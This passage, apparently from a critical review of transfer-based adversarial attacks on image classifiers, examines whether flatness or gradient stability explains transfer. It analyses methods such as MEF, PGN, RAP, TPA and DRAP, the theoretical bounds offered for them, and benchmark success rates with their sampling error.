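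MEF approximates the minimum with neighbourhood conditional sampling. It draws N random points within γ of the current image and moves each one by ξ in the direction that lowers its loss. It then averages the gradients at the moved points and takes the usual step to increase the loss. A direct implementation needs two gradients per sample, one to choose the direction and one at the moved point.

MEF avoids the first gradient computation by reusing the gradients from the previous outer step. With 20 samples, it needs 20 gradients per step, compared with 40 for PGN. Qiu and colleagues justify this by noting that the adversarial image moves very little between steps. However, the samples are drawn at random again at each step, so a new point has no special connection with the old point whose gradient it reuses. That gradient may therefore be a poor guide to the direction in which the loss decreases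 from the new point.

The printed algorithms also differ in the direction of the step. The conditional sampling algorithm subtracts the sign of the gradient, which lowers the loss. The full attack algorithm adds the sign of the stored gradient, which raises the loss if the gradient has not changed much. This may be a misprint. But if the code also adds it, MEF computes its gradients at points of higher loss, much like the gradient-guided sampling of Niu and colleagues, and its success would be little evidence for the value of avoiding low points. Anyone reproducing MEF needs to check that line.

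Qiu and colleagues report that MEF beats PGN by 4 percentage points on average with half the compute, and by 8 points with the same compute. Their evaluation covers 22 models and 24 transfer attacks. The comparison is more useful than most in this literature because it includes results at equal compute. They also report a further gain of 15 points against defended models when they combine MEF with input augmentation.

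The worst-case account does not easily explain the results of the gradient-reuse test. On 100 images, the test replaced MEF's reused gradients with a proper inner search of one to four steps. A more thorough search needed more outer steps and transferred less well. Even after 100 outer steps, the versions with an inner search succeeded on 84% to 90% of images, while MEF with reused gradients reached 90% to 98% within ten. If transfer depended on a high worst-case loss, a better search for the worst case should have improved it.

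Qin and colleagues found the opposite for RAP, where more inner steps within the same radius improved the success rate. Their test used targeted attacks and 400 outer steps, which may be enough for a demanding inner search to help. At ten steps, RAP's inner loop lowered the success rate in most of their untargeted tests, much as Qiu and colleagues found. A rough search for low points may be best when an attack has few steps, but neither group tested this directly.

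### Surviving blur and compression

An adversarial image may be compressed, resized or rotated before it reaches the victim. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed the inverse gradient sample-based attack (IGSA) to survive such changes. IGSA makes copies of the current image with random noise added, moves each copy in the direction that most damages the attack, and updates the image to succeed on these damaged copies. This is close to RAP with many random starting points and a single inner step.

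What it adds to the flatness account is mainly theoretical. Let C be the loss that a targeted attack tries to lower. Zhang and colleagues show that, for small noise of variance σ², the expected loss after the damaging step is roughly

C + ‖∇C‖² + (σ²/2) · tr(H)

Here tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the curvatures along all pixel directions. The damaging step produces the second term, because moving along the gradient raises the loss in proportion to the gradient's squared length. The random noise produces the third. Minimizing the total therefore penalizes both slope and curvature. This links the two main approaches, since a RAP-style inner step implicitly adds a PGN-style penalty.

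Zhang and colleagues also calculate that random sampling would need about 350 million times as many samples to match the damaging step on a 256 by 256 image. Their calculation assumes a convex loss and a step that brings the sample only 0.01% closer to the worst disturbance. Random sampling needs vastly more samples to get even that much closer in a space with nearly 200,000 dimensions, so the result mostly shows how poorly random sampling finds a worst case.

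Used alone, IGSA transferred well, but ILPD, an attack that changes the surrogate's intermediate features, transferred better. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, IGSA succeeded on 83.0% of images against ResNet-34 and 79.2% against a vision transformer, compared with 86.0% and 83.1% for ILPD. IGSA was more useful in combination, raising the direction tuning attack's success rate from 66.7% to 83.0% on ResNet-34 and from 61.7% to 78.5% on the transformer. Adding it to ILPD raised the success rate by three points on ResNet-34 and lowered it by a fraction of a point on the transformer. PGN was not part of this comparison, but in a separate timing measurement IGSA took about two-thirds as long as PGN (0.423 against 0.659).

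The disturbance tests independently check whether PGN's images lie in flat regions. If they do, they should survive blur and compression better than MI-FGSM's. In targeted attacks on three networks, most methods succeeded on nearly every image before the disturbance. PGN did worse than MI-FGSM in five of the six comparisons after blur or JPEG compression. On VGG-19, the success rates after blurring were 33.3% for PGN, 66.7% for MI-FGSM and 87.5% for IGSA. PGN did better than MI-FGSM after rotation on two of the three networks, but rotation changes pixel values far more than a small neighbourhood would cover.

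This test also has limits. It probably used only about 48 images, since almost all the percentages for VGG-19 are multiples of 1/48. PGN was designed for untargeted attacks with far fewer steps than the 100 used here. A region that is flat on average can also be steep in the few directions in which blur and compression change images. Even so, the plots along random directions would not have predicted PGN's poor result on VGG-19.

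## Does stability or flatness explain why attacks transfer?

Papers on these attacks often don't separate three claims: that an update rule follows a steadier direction, that it ends on a flatter maximum, and that the steadiness or flatness makes the image transfer. An attack could follow a steadier direction, reach a flatter maximum and transfer better than its rivals without either property causing the better transfer.

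The stability and flatness claims need different evidence. Showing that a direction is steadier requires comparing gradients that share no terms, because a momentum total looks steady whatever the surrogate. A test of flatness has to include the steepest nearby direction, which random directions mostly miss. Neither measurement can establish that steadiness or flatness causes transfer. A causal test has to change one of them while holding fixed everything else that affects transfer.

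Adding a flatness penalty to an attack does not isolate the effect of flatness. Ge and colleagues describe their gradient penalty, which improved both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, as the first empirical validation that flat maxima can give good transferability. Their results validate the penalty itself, which also changes where the attack computes its gradients and may change the surrogate's loss and the size of the perturbation.

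Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, an early version of the MEF paper, define a flat maximum as a region where the loss has a high mean and a low standard deviation. They support the definition with rank correlations, which cannot separate cause from association either. The definition does help to connect the attacks. If random noise shifts each pixel value by up to ξ and the loss is nearly linear over that distance, its standard deviation is

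σ ≈ (ξ/√3) · ‖∇J‖₂

Penalising the spread of the loss is then the same as penalising its slope, which is how Qiu and colleagues derive PGN as a special case. Their derivation requires ξ to be small, but PGN samples up to 48 grey levels away.

### The analogy with training

The momentum, averaging and flatness explanations all draw on Dong and colleagues' analogy between crafting an adversarial example and training a network. The analogy treats the surrogate as training data and the victim as new data, so whatever helps a network do well on new data should help an adversarial image transfer. It has had some success with momentum and with attacks on several surrogates at once.

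The analogy with training fits an attack on a single surrogate much less well. In training, momentum and variance reduction average out the noise from random batches, but an attack on one fixed surrogate has no such noise. Averaging the surrogate's gradients may still help by smoothing its loss, but it does not bring the attacker closer to the gradient of a larger population of models.

An attacker who uses a single surrogate is also fitting 268,203 pixel values to one training example. No theory of learning would guarantee that the result generalises to other models. Transfer presumably works because networks trained on the same task resemble one another, and the optimiser can only exploit a resemblance that already exists.

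Theories of generalisation also usually assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, point out that this assumption fails for transfer attacks. A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer may have been trained on the same photographs, but their architectures and training methods differ so much that they are not random draws from the same population.

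Flatness is a disputed explanation even for generalisation, where the idea originated. *Transferability Bound Theory* (Fan, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) cites two of the main objections. Dinh and colleagues showed that networks with sharp minima can do well on test data, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found no strong correlation between flatness and generalisation, particularly in large networks.

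One problem is that measured sharpness depends on how the network's weights are scaled. With ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise, doubling the weights and biases feeding a layer and halving the weights leaving it changes the sharpness but none of the outputs. Flatness around an image has a similar problem, although it comes from rescaling the surrogate's scores, since rescaling pixels would change the picture. Doubling all the final scores before the surrogate converts them to probabilities changes the slope and curvature of the loss around every image without changing any classification. A flatness value therefore partly reflects how confident the surrogate is.

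*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* acknowledges a lack of concrete evidence linking generalisation to transfer, and tries to provide some. It plots the success of MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM on seven victims against each victim's own loss, and finds that images with a higher loss on a victim fool it more often. This is close to true by definition, since the loss measures how wrong the victim is. The plot does not connect success or loss to flatness on the surrogate.

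### A bound on what transfer loses

Fan and colleagues tried to replace the analogy with a theorem. Let J be the surrogate's loss, Jᵥ the victim's, and D = Jᵥ − J the gap between them. An attacker wants J to be high on the adversarial image x + δ and D to be close to zero there, so that little of the loss disappears on the way to the victim. The theorem bounds the average of D(x + δ)² over natural images by the average of a sum with three parts:

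- model difference: D(x)² + C · ‖δ‖² · ‖∇D(x)‖²
- first-order gradient: (1 + C) · ‖δ‖² · ‖∇J(x + δ)‖²
- second-order gradient: 2 · ‖δ‖² · Σᵢ |∂²J(x + δ)/∂xᵢ²|

C is a constant of at most 1 that depends on how the probability of natural images varies from point to point.

The model-difference part compares the two networks on the clean image. Fan and colleagues expect it to be small because both networks normally classify that image correctly and with little loss. They conclude that a surrogate only has to agree with the victim's predictions on natural images and need not share its architecture. This conclusion seems too optimistic. When two networks are both confident and correct, both have tiny gradients at the clean image, so the difference is tiny even if the gradients point in unrelated directions. Agreement at the clean image is therefore weak evidence of how the networks behave at x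 + δ.

The first-order part is the squared slope of the surrogate's loss at the adversarial image, and the second-order part is the sum of the loss's curvature along each pixel. Only these parts depend on the direction of the perturbation, so they are the parts an update rule can influence.

The proof starts with a linear approximation of D between x and x + δ. Squaring this approximation produces the squared gradients of both networks and a cross term. The attacker cannot compute the victim's gradient, so Fan and colleagues replace it with the surrogate's gradient plus the difference between the two networks on clean images. Integration by parts turns the cross term into second derivatives.

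They need several assumptions:

- The perturbation is small.
- Natural images have a bounded probability density with a bounded gradient.
- An adversarial image is less likely to occur in nature than the original.
- The surrogate's loss on the adversarial image is at least as high as the victim's.
- The surrogate has a ResNet-like architecture made of linear layers and ReLU units.

The attacker can choose the architecture, and transfer would hardly be a problem if victims had the higher loss. The assumption that the perturbation is small is harder to accept. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical MI-FGSM perturbation has a squared length ‖δ‖² of about 545, which multiplies nearly every term. Fan and colleagues reply that an attack takes many small steps and the approximation is accurate for each. But the errors can add up, and the theorem contains derivatives only at the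 start and end of the path.

A more basic problem is that the proof treats δ as the same for every image when it shifts the distribution of images by δ. A single shift cannot make every image less likely, because the probabilities must still add up to one, so this step conflicts with the assumption about natural images. The final step from the gap to the victim's loss also looks wrong. If D² is at most K, the victim's loss is at least J − √K, but the printed bound is Jᵥ² ≥ |J² − K|. With J = 4 and K = 4, the victim's loss could be as low as 2, while the printed bound puts it at about 3.5 or more. The theorem is probably best read as a reasoned list of factors that might matter.

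### Why a small gradient is not enough

Fan and colleagues use f(x) = sin(x²) to argue that flatness alone is not enough. Its slope is 2x cos(x²) and its second derivative is 2cos(x²) − 4x² sin(x²).

| x | f(x) | Size of slope | Size of second derivative | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.81 | 0.61 | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 0 | 6.28 | 6.28 |

The slope is zero at the top of the first peak (x = 1.25), but the peak is sharply curved and the sum is large. The sum is smallest at x = 0.81, where the slope is not small. An attacker who minimised only the slope would therefore not minimise the bound.

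The arithmetic is right, but it relies on calling a point flat when the slope at that single point is zero. Every smooth peak passes this test, however narrow. Attacks that seek flat maxima use a neighbourhood instead. Ge and colleagues define flatness by the largest gradient near the image. By that definition the peak of sin(x²) is not flat, because a tenth of a unit away the slope's magnitude is 0.55 on one side and 0.70 on the other. The second-order part of the bound also measures flatness, so two of the three parts favour flat regions. The bound therefore supports the flatness account considerably more than the paper's conclusion suggests.

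The example also contains only one function, so it cannot show anything about transfer, which takes two.

An upper bound guarantees a small gap only when the bound itself is small, since the true gap may be far below a large bound. The bound in this theorem has other terms besides flatness, so the theorem does not promise transfer from flatness alone. This does not identify a flat image that fails to transfer, or make flatness useless. We can show that flatness gives no guarantee without using the theorem. If a victim ignores all the patterns the surrogate relies on, the perturbation will not fool it, however flat the surrogate's loss.

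### TPA

The attack that Fan and colleagues derive from the bound, called TPA for "theoretically provable attack", avoids second derivatives. It maximises

J(x + δ) − λ · average of ‖∇J(x + δ + Δ)‖₂

where Δ is random noise of up to b = 16 grey levels and λ = 5. The argument is that if the slope is close to zero everywhere near the image, it cannot be changing much, so the curvature should be small as well. This holds for a smooth surface but not in general. The ripple 0.0001 · sin(1000x) never has a slope above 0.1, but its second derivative reaches 100.

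TPA's penalty is very close to PGN's. Both attacks penalise the gradient's length at random neighbours of the image, and both estimate the required second derivatives from the difference between two ordinary gradients. TPA evaluates the loss at the image itself, samples 10 neighbours within 16 grey levels and takes its second gradient slightly uphill. PGN evaluates the loss at the neighbours, samples 20 of them within 48 grey levels and takes its second gradient downhill. Fan and colleagues describe TPA as fundamentally different from earlier methods, which they say penalise the gradient only at the adversarial image. That is a fair description of GNP but not of PGN, which they cite but do not compare with TPA.

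Every attack ran for 20 steps with ε = 16 on 10,000 images drawn at random from ImageNet. These are some of the success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. BSR is an input augmentation that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer | Swin transformer | Hardened Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 68.6% | 43.1% | 55.9% | 43.2% |
| RAP | 93.8% | 62.6% | 60.8% | 51.0% |
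| BSR | 93.6% | 82.3% | 77.1% | 56.4% |
| TPA | 98.7% | 93.5% | 91.0% | 72.8% |

The lead on transformers is striking, but RAP ran for only 20 steps instead of its usual 400. The success rates also probably include images that the victim models misclassify without any attack, since plain I-FGSM scored 33.5% on the hardened network, where other papers report a few per cent.

Fan and colleagues also tried 100 of TPA's images on commercial systems and asked a volunteer to grade the answers. If the two worst of the five grades count as success, the attack succeeded on 79 images with Google's image classifier, 56 with GPT-4 (2023) and 62 with Claude 3 (2024). GPT-4 and Claude 3 are language models that can describe images. The volunteer did not know which images had been altered, but the table of grades has no row for clean images, so the counts include errors the models would have made anyway.

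The most useful experiment on the question of cause varied λ from 0.1 to 10. As λ increased, attack success rose and then fell. Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to the attack weighting flatness so heavily that it no longer raises the surrogate's loss enough. This explanation is plausible, and it means that changing λ changes both flatness and loss.

TPA did far less well when Zheng and colleagues tested it with five surrogates, 31 victims and ε = 4. It averaged 28.2%, below MI-FGSM's 30.1% and PGN's 34.5%. Yet TPA had much steadier gradients than PGN in the MEF paper's measurements. The set-ups differ, but steadier gradients do not predict which of these two attacks transfers better.

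### Flatness together with diverse surrogates

Two of the researchers behind RAP returned to the problem with a different theorem in the 2025 paper by Zheng and colleagues. They imagine one population of possible surrogates and another of possible victims. The attacker draws K surrogates and wants to limit the average failure on the victims. In simplified form, with high probability,

failure on victims ≤ failure on the K surrogates + sharpness + model discrepancy + confidence term

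Sharpness is how much the failure can grow when the image moves by up to ρ in the worst direction, and RAP is designed to reduce it. Model discrepancy measures how differently the surrogate and victim populations respond to images that already fool the surrogates. The sharpness part comes from PAC-Bayes theory, a standard way of bounding errors on new data, with the image in place of the trained model and the surrogates in place of the data. The discrepancy part accounts for victims coming from a different population than the surrogates, which PAC-Bayes does not cover.

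This theorem is a more careful version of the training analogy, and it shows that the analogy offers little to an attacker with one surrogate. The confidence term has K − 1 in its denominator, so it is infinite when K = 1. The term is large even with the values used in the attack built on the theorem, where K is 200 and the perturbation limit is eight times the search radius ρ. For an image with 268,203 values, it is about 37 if both distances are measured in the same way, while the failure score cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 1 would take roughly 280,000 surrogates. Like the bound of Fan and colleagues, the theorem can guide the design of attacks but gives no useful guarantee in practice.

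The DRAP attack starts with five networks: two convolutional networks and a vision transformer with ordinary training, plus a convolutional network and a transformer with adversarial training. Zheng and colleagues trained each for another 40 epochs at a high learning rate and saved a copy after every epoch, for a total of 200 surrogates. For each surrogate in turn, DRAP finds a reverse perturbation in five small steps, computes the gradient there and updates the image with momentum. The reverse perturbation can change a pixel value by at most half a grey level, whereas RAP usually allows 16, so "flat" refers to a far smaller neighbourhood in DRAP.

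DRAP averaged 46.2% over the 31 victims, compared with 25.4% for RAP on the five original networks. Zheng and colleagues then removed DRAP's two components separately. For the last row below, they removed all surrogates of one type and tested on victims of that type.

| Version | Ordinary convolutional | Ordinary transformer | Hardened convolutional | Hardened transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 80.2% | 42.6% | 24.9% | 20.2% |
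| No sharpness penalty | 77.7% | 36.3% | 24.1% | 20.0% |
| No surrogates of the victim's type | 47.8% | 35.2% | 23.7% | 16.6% |

Dropping the sharpness penalty lowered attack success by 2.5 points over all victims, and by 1.1 to 2.2 points in versions that also used input augmentation. Dropping the matching surrogates lowered it by 32.5 points on ordinary convolutional networks and by 1.2 to 7.4 points on the other groups. The two ablations are not quite comparable, because the second covers only the victims it should hurt most. On ordinary transformers, the two reductions were similar.

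Still, the attack without any sharpness penalty reached 43.6% overall, well above MI-FGSM's 30.1% on the five original networks. Most of DRAP's advantage must therefore come from the 200 surrogates and the way it steps through them. The flatness penalty appears to add a small but real improvement, and by my count of the published settings, it raises the number of gradients needed per image from 200 to 1,075.

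### Interactions between parts of the perturbation

In *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) base their explanation on interactions within the perturbation rather than on stability or flatness. They divide the perturbation into regions, 16 by 16 in their experiments, and examine how much the regions depend on one another to fool the surrogate.

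Let v(S) be the rise in the surrogate's loss when the attacker applies only the regions in a set S. The interaction between regions a and b is the average, over sets S of other regions, of

[v(S with a and b) − v(S with a)] − [v(S with b) − v(S)]

The interaction between two regions of a perturbation, a and b, is the extra effect b has on the loss when a is present. If each region alone raises the loss by 1 and the two together raise it by 3, their interaction is 1. The definition comes from game theory, where it measures how much two players gain by cooperating. Zhang and colleagues argue that perturbations with smaller interactions transfer better, and that twelve existing methods reduce these interactions.

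The proof approximates the surrogate's loss by a quadratic function with Hessian H. If each region's interaction with itself is included, the interactions add up to δᵀHδ, the curvature of the loss along the perturbation δ. The explanation based on interactions is therefore closer to flatness than its vocabulary suggests, although it concerns the line from the clean image to the adversarial one, not the neighbourhood of the adversarial image.

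Plain gradient ascent with many tiny steps favours curved directions. Along a direction with curvature λ, a single step of size β multiplies the gradient by β, while many tiny steps of the same total size multiply it by (e^(βλ) − 1)/λ. When βλ = 2, the factor for tiny steps is 3.2 times larger, and without curvature the two factors are equal. Multi-step attacks therefore produce larger interactions than single-step attacks, and Zhang and colleagues combine this with the earlier finding that multi-step attacks transfer worse. They then try to prove, separately for each of the twelve methods, that it produces smaller interactions than plain ascent.

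They explain why interactions should matter in terms of the runner-up class. If the surrogate ranks "dog" second for an image of a cat, the attack pushes the image towards "dog", which helps little against a victim that ranks "horse" second. Under further assumptions, they prove that interactions are smaller when the surrogate spreads its probability more evenly over the wrong classes, so that the attack mainly lowers its confidence in "cat".

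Of the twelve methods, only momentum, averaging over Gaussian noise, and RAP are update rules of the kind discussed here. Most of the others change the surrogate or the loss. The proofs do not cover Nesterov lookahead, variance tuning or PGN, and the proof for noise averaging covers only a single step.

The proofs also leave out the sign function and clipping, which matters a great deal for momentum. Without the sign, momentum lags behind the growing gradient. With the same total step size, its perturbation is therefore at most as long as plain ascent's in every direction, and usually shorter, which makes δᵀHδ smaller. In the real attack, momentum probably makes the perturbation much longer. The proposition about MI-FGSM may still hold there, but the proof does not show that it does.

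The experiments are more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues added an interaction penalty to PGD and ran it for 100 steps on 1,000 images. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the victim, the success rate rose from 27.4% to 56.9%, close to the 58.4% they measured for noise averaging and above the 46.2% for momentum. When they repeated the test with a cap on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the rate rose from 64.2% to 84.3%. With or without the penalty, PGD probably uses most of that allowance after 100 steps, so a larger perturbation is unlikely to explain the gain.

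When Zhang and colleagues minimised interactions alone, without trying to raise the surrogate's loss, the images still transferred moderately well. This complicates the causal reading, because the interaction penalty evidently makes images adversarial by itself, rather than only favouring the more transferable of two equally strong perturbations.

### Holding loss and size fixed

Testing whether flatness causes transfer would require many adversarial versions of each photograph, with the same surrogate loss and the same Euclidean perturbation length but different flatness in the surrounding loss. An attacker could produce them by varying a flatness penalty from negative to positive and keeping only the images that match on loss and length. A separate search for the steepest nearby drop in loss would then measure flatness independently of the attack. If the flatter images fooled more victim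 models, the evidence that flatness causes transfer would be much stronger.

Flatness must be compared at matched loss because cross-entropy ties the two together. Suppose the surrogate has two classes, and the wrong class's logit lead over the right one grows at a constant rate as the image moves. Raising that lead from 0 to 5 lifts the loss from 0.7 to 5.0, roughly doubles the slope, and divides the curvature by about 38. The loss around the image is then less flat as measured by slope but much flatter as measured by curvature, even though the lead grew at the same rate throughout.

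The correlation test by Zhang and colleagues is the closest to this design. They attacked 50 ImageNet images with many different settings and stopped every run when the perturbation reached the same Euclidean length. They found a strong negative correlation between interactions on the surrogate and harm to the victim, in both directions between ResNets and DenseNets. Since interactions approximate curvature along the perturbation, this is evidence that something like flatness is associated with transfer even when perturbations are the same size. But they did not match the surrogate's loss, and the settings that changed the interactions may have changed the loss too. No published study seems to have fixed both perturbation size and surrogate loss.

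## How the methods rank across victims and settings

Papers on new update rules use different photographs, software and victims, so their success rates cannot be combined into a ranking. In a February 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran 27 update rules in a single set-up. They shrank 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and attacked a ResNet-50 with ε = 16 and, by default, ten steps of 1.6. They counted any wrong label as a success.

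The images were tested on eight ordinary models and five defences. The ordinary models were the ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The defences were an adversarially trained network; HGD, NRP and DiffPure, which try to clean the image before it reaches a classifier; and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote.

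The first column below is the published average over all 13 models. The other columns average the same results over fewer models.

| Attack | All 13 models | Without the surrogate | Three convolutional victims | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 21.7% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| NI-FGSM | 40.0% | 35.0% | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| VMI-FGSM | 52.7% | 48.8% | 65.0% | 46.7% |
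| RAP | 53.6% | 49.8% | 78.9% | 43.1% |
| EMI-FGSM | 54.7% | 50.9% | 76.9% | 44.4% |
| GRA | 67.9% | 65.4% | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| PGN | 70.6% | 68.2% | 86.8% | 67.3% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 75.7% | 93.6% | 81.6% |

The published average includes the surrogate, which nearly every attack fools on more than 95% of images. This raises the averages of weak attacks most, adding 6 points to I-FGSM's and less than 2 to MEF's. Leaving the surrogate out does not change the ranking.

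The five best attacks, MEF, PGN, FGSRA, GRA and GAA, all combine gradients from several points near the image. GNP, which penalises the gradient's length without PGN's random neighbours, averaged only 43.6%, about five points more than MI-FGSM. In the PGN paper's experiments, most of the method's gain also appeared to come from averaging, and a modest part from the flatness penalty.

Newer attacks were often no better than VMI-FGSM. Ten of the 21 attacks listed after it had a lower average. AdaMSI-FGM, which adapts both the momentum and the step size, reached 39.9%, and AI-FGTM reached 36.3%. Wang and colleagues take such results as a sign of unfair comparisons in earlier papers. This criticism is a little harsh on AI-FGTM, which computes far fewer gradients than VMI-FGSM, but AI-FGTM also had a lower average than MI-FGSM, which computes the same number of gradients as AI-FGTM.

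The benchmark contradicts Yang and colleagues' finding that their direction tuning attack, DTA, transfers slightly better from a ResNet-50 than VMI-FGSM does. They reported 87.7% for DTA and 84.5% for VMI-FGSM on ordinary victims. In the benchmark, DTA averaged 41.2%, and VMI-FGSM beat it on all seven ordinary victims. Both studies used the same surrogate architecture, so the discrepancy probably comes from the code or the settings.

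The benchmark almost certainly ran RAP for more than ten steps. Qin and colleagues found that after ten steps, RAP halved MI-FGSM's success rate on Inception-v3, and late-start RAP was still identical to MI-FGSM. In the benchmark, however, RAP scored 63.0% on Inception-v3 and MI-FGSM scored 37.4%.

### Transformers and defences

The choice of victim changes both the size of the gains and the order of the attacks.

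| Attack | ViT | Adversarially trained | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 7.5% | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 14.5% | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 31.9% | 41.9% | 47.5% | 30.5% | 61.3% | 22.9% |
| RAP | 23.8% | 42.9% | 26.5% | 32.0% | 65.6% | 21.0% |
| EMI-FGSM | 25.2% | 43.6% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 67.3% | 19.1% |
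| GRA | 46.3% | 49.7% | 73.6% | 43.1% | 75.4% | 41.3% |
| PGN | 50.1% | 49.0% | 75.2% | 42.3% | 78.0% | 44.5% |
| MEF | 68.4% | 47.6% | 86.7% | 41.2% | 81.6% | 44.3% |

On the ViT, MEF succeeded almost five times as often as MI-FGSM. On the adversarially trained network, MEF's success rate was only 8 points higher than I-FGSM's, and GRA and PGN both did slightly better than MEF. GRA also did better than MEF against randomised smoothing. HGD offered much less protection. MEF fooled it on 86.7% of images, compared with an average of 81.6% for MEF on the undefended transformers.

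VMI-FGSM, RAP and EMI-FGSM have almost the same overall average, but they do well on different victims. RAP was 14 points ahead of VMI-FGSM on the convolutional networks, 4 points behind on the transformers and 21 points behind on HGD. A benchmark with more convolutional victims would put RAP clearly ahead, and one with more transformers would favour VMI-FGSM.

Most of the successes against the adversarially trained network are probably images it would misclassify without an attack. The weakest attack on it in the benchmark, a trained generator called ADA, scored 38.4%. If the network misclassifies about that share of clean photographs, MI-FGSM fools it on roughly 4% of the rest and MEF on 15%. On that assumption, the better update rules still raise the success rate severalfold, but from a very low base.

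### A check on robust victims

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, avoid most of this problem by counting a success only when the attack changes the model's prediction. They used an ordinary WideResNet-50-2 to make adversarial versions of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, then tested them on two ResNet-50s, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training.

| Attack | Ordinary, ε = 16 | Robust, ε = 16 | Ordinary, ε = 4 | Robust, ε = 4 |
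|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 88.8% | 10.5% | 57.8% | 1.5% |
| VMI-FGSM | 94.8% | 12.7% | 66.8% | 1.7% |
| VNI-FGSM | 96.9% | 13.2% | 68.0% | 1.9% |

Variance tuning here used five neighbours instead of the usual 20, which may have lowered its result by a few points. Even so, results vary far less between attacks than between victims. Using five times as many steps did not help much, with MI-FGSM reaching 12.7% on the robust network and VNI-FGSM 15.0%.

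Changing the surrogate made more difference. When Djilani and colleagues replaced ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones, success against robust victims rose by an average of 6.4 points across the attacks they tested, but success against an ordinary ResNet-50 fell by 35 points. They also found that the gradients of robust victims are closer in direction to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones. An update rule can only extract directions already present in the surrogate's gradients, which may be why averaging achieves so little here.

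The 2026 benchmark also suggests that the choice of update rule may be secondary for an attacker who can retrain the surrogate. One of its attacks, DRA, fine-tunes the surrogate to bring its gradients closer to those of the data distribution, then by default uses MI-FGSM as the update rule. DRA averaged 86.4% over the 13 models and reached 70.8% on the adversarially trained one, while MI-FGSM on the unmodified ResNet-50 averaged 38.3%.

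### Which gaps could be chance?

A success rate measured on 1,000 photographs is only an estimate of the rate over all similar photographs. If the true rate is p, its standard error is

√[p(1 − p) / 1000]

The standard error is 1.6 percentage points when p is 50% and 0.7 points when p is 5%. If two attacks with rates near 50% ran on separate sets of photographs, the gap between their rates would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gap of less than about 4.4 points could easily be chance.

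In the benchmark all the attacks share the same photographs, which usually makes the comparison more precise. A photograph that is easy to attack tends to be easy for both methods, and such photographs cancel out of the difference. Suppose only the first attack fools the victim on a share a of the photographs, and only the second does on a share b. The standard error of the gap is then

√[(a + b − (a − b)²) / 1000]

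A two-point gap could come from a = 6% and b = 4%, or from a = 16% and b = 14%. The standard error is 1.0 point in the first case and 1.7 in the second, so the same gap could be borderline or unremarkable. Wang and colleagues publish only each attack's total, so readers can't work out a and b.

MEF's 18-point lead over PGN on the ViT is far too large to be sampling error. NI-FGSM's 8.6-point lead over MI-FGSM on VGG-16 is also reliable. But lookahead gained only 1.5 points on Inception-v3 and 0.9 on the ViT, too little to establish an advantage on either. On the adversarially trained network, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM all lie within 2.2 points of each other, so their order there means very little.

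The averages are somewhat more reliable than single success rates, but by less than a factor of √13, because all 13 models were tested on the same photographs and an unusually easy set would raise many of the results together. The standard error of an average is between 0.4 and 1.6 points. The averages of VMI-FGSM, RAP and EMI-FGSM span two points, and their order depends on the mix of victims, so I would not put much weight on that order.

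With 5,000 photographs, Djilani and colleagues can detect smaller differences. At ε = 16, VNI-FGSM leads MI-FGSM by 2.7 points on the robust network, which is about four standard errors even ignoring that both methods were tested on the same photographs. At ε = 4, the lead is 0.3 points, which could be chance.

All of this concerns only the choice of photographs. The DTA results differ between two papers by far more than sampling error can explain, so differences in set-up are probably the bigger problem.

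### Steps, step size and decay

Ten steps became the standard because Dong and colleagues used ten for MI-FGSM. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* examines how attacks perform when each gets settings that suit it. The experiments used VGG-16 as the surrogate and 10,000 photographs, ten from each ImageNet class. They varied the number of steps from 1 to 20, the step size from 0.8 to 1.2 times ε/T, and the decay factor μ from 0 to 2.

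| Attack | Average success, default settings | Average success, best settings |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.1% | 51.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 55.6% | 56.7% |
| NI-FGSM | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| GI-FGSM | 60.7% | 61.7% |
| EMI-FGSM | 65.0% | 67.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 69.5% | 73.8% |

Tuning reduced MI-FGSM's lead over I-FGSM from 19.5 points to 5.1. The tuned scores are slightly inflated, because they presumably come from the settings that did best on the victims, and a real attacker couldn't observe those results. But every attack had the same advantage, and none except I-FGSM gained more than 4.3 points.

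The best number of steps varies widely between attacks. I-FGSM got worse as the number of steps rose, GI-FGSM did best at five, and VMI-FGSM was still improving at 20. A separate test on Google's image-recognition service used tuned settings of two steps for I-FGSM, five for MI-FGSM and 32 for VMI-FGSM. Tuning raised the average success rate of five attacks on that service from 23.6% to 35.2%, but the test used only 100 photographs.

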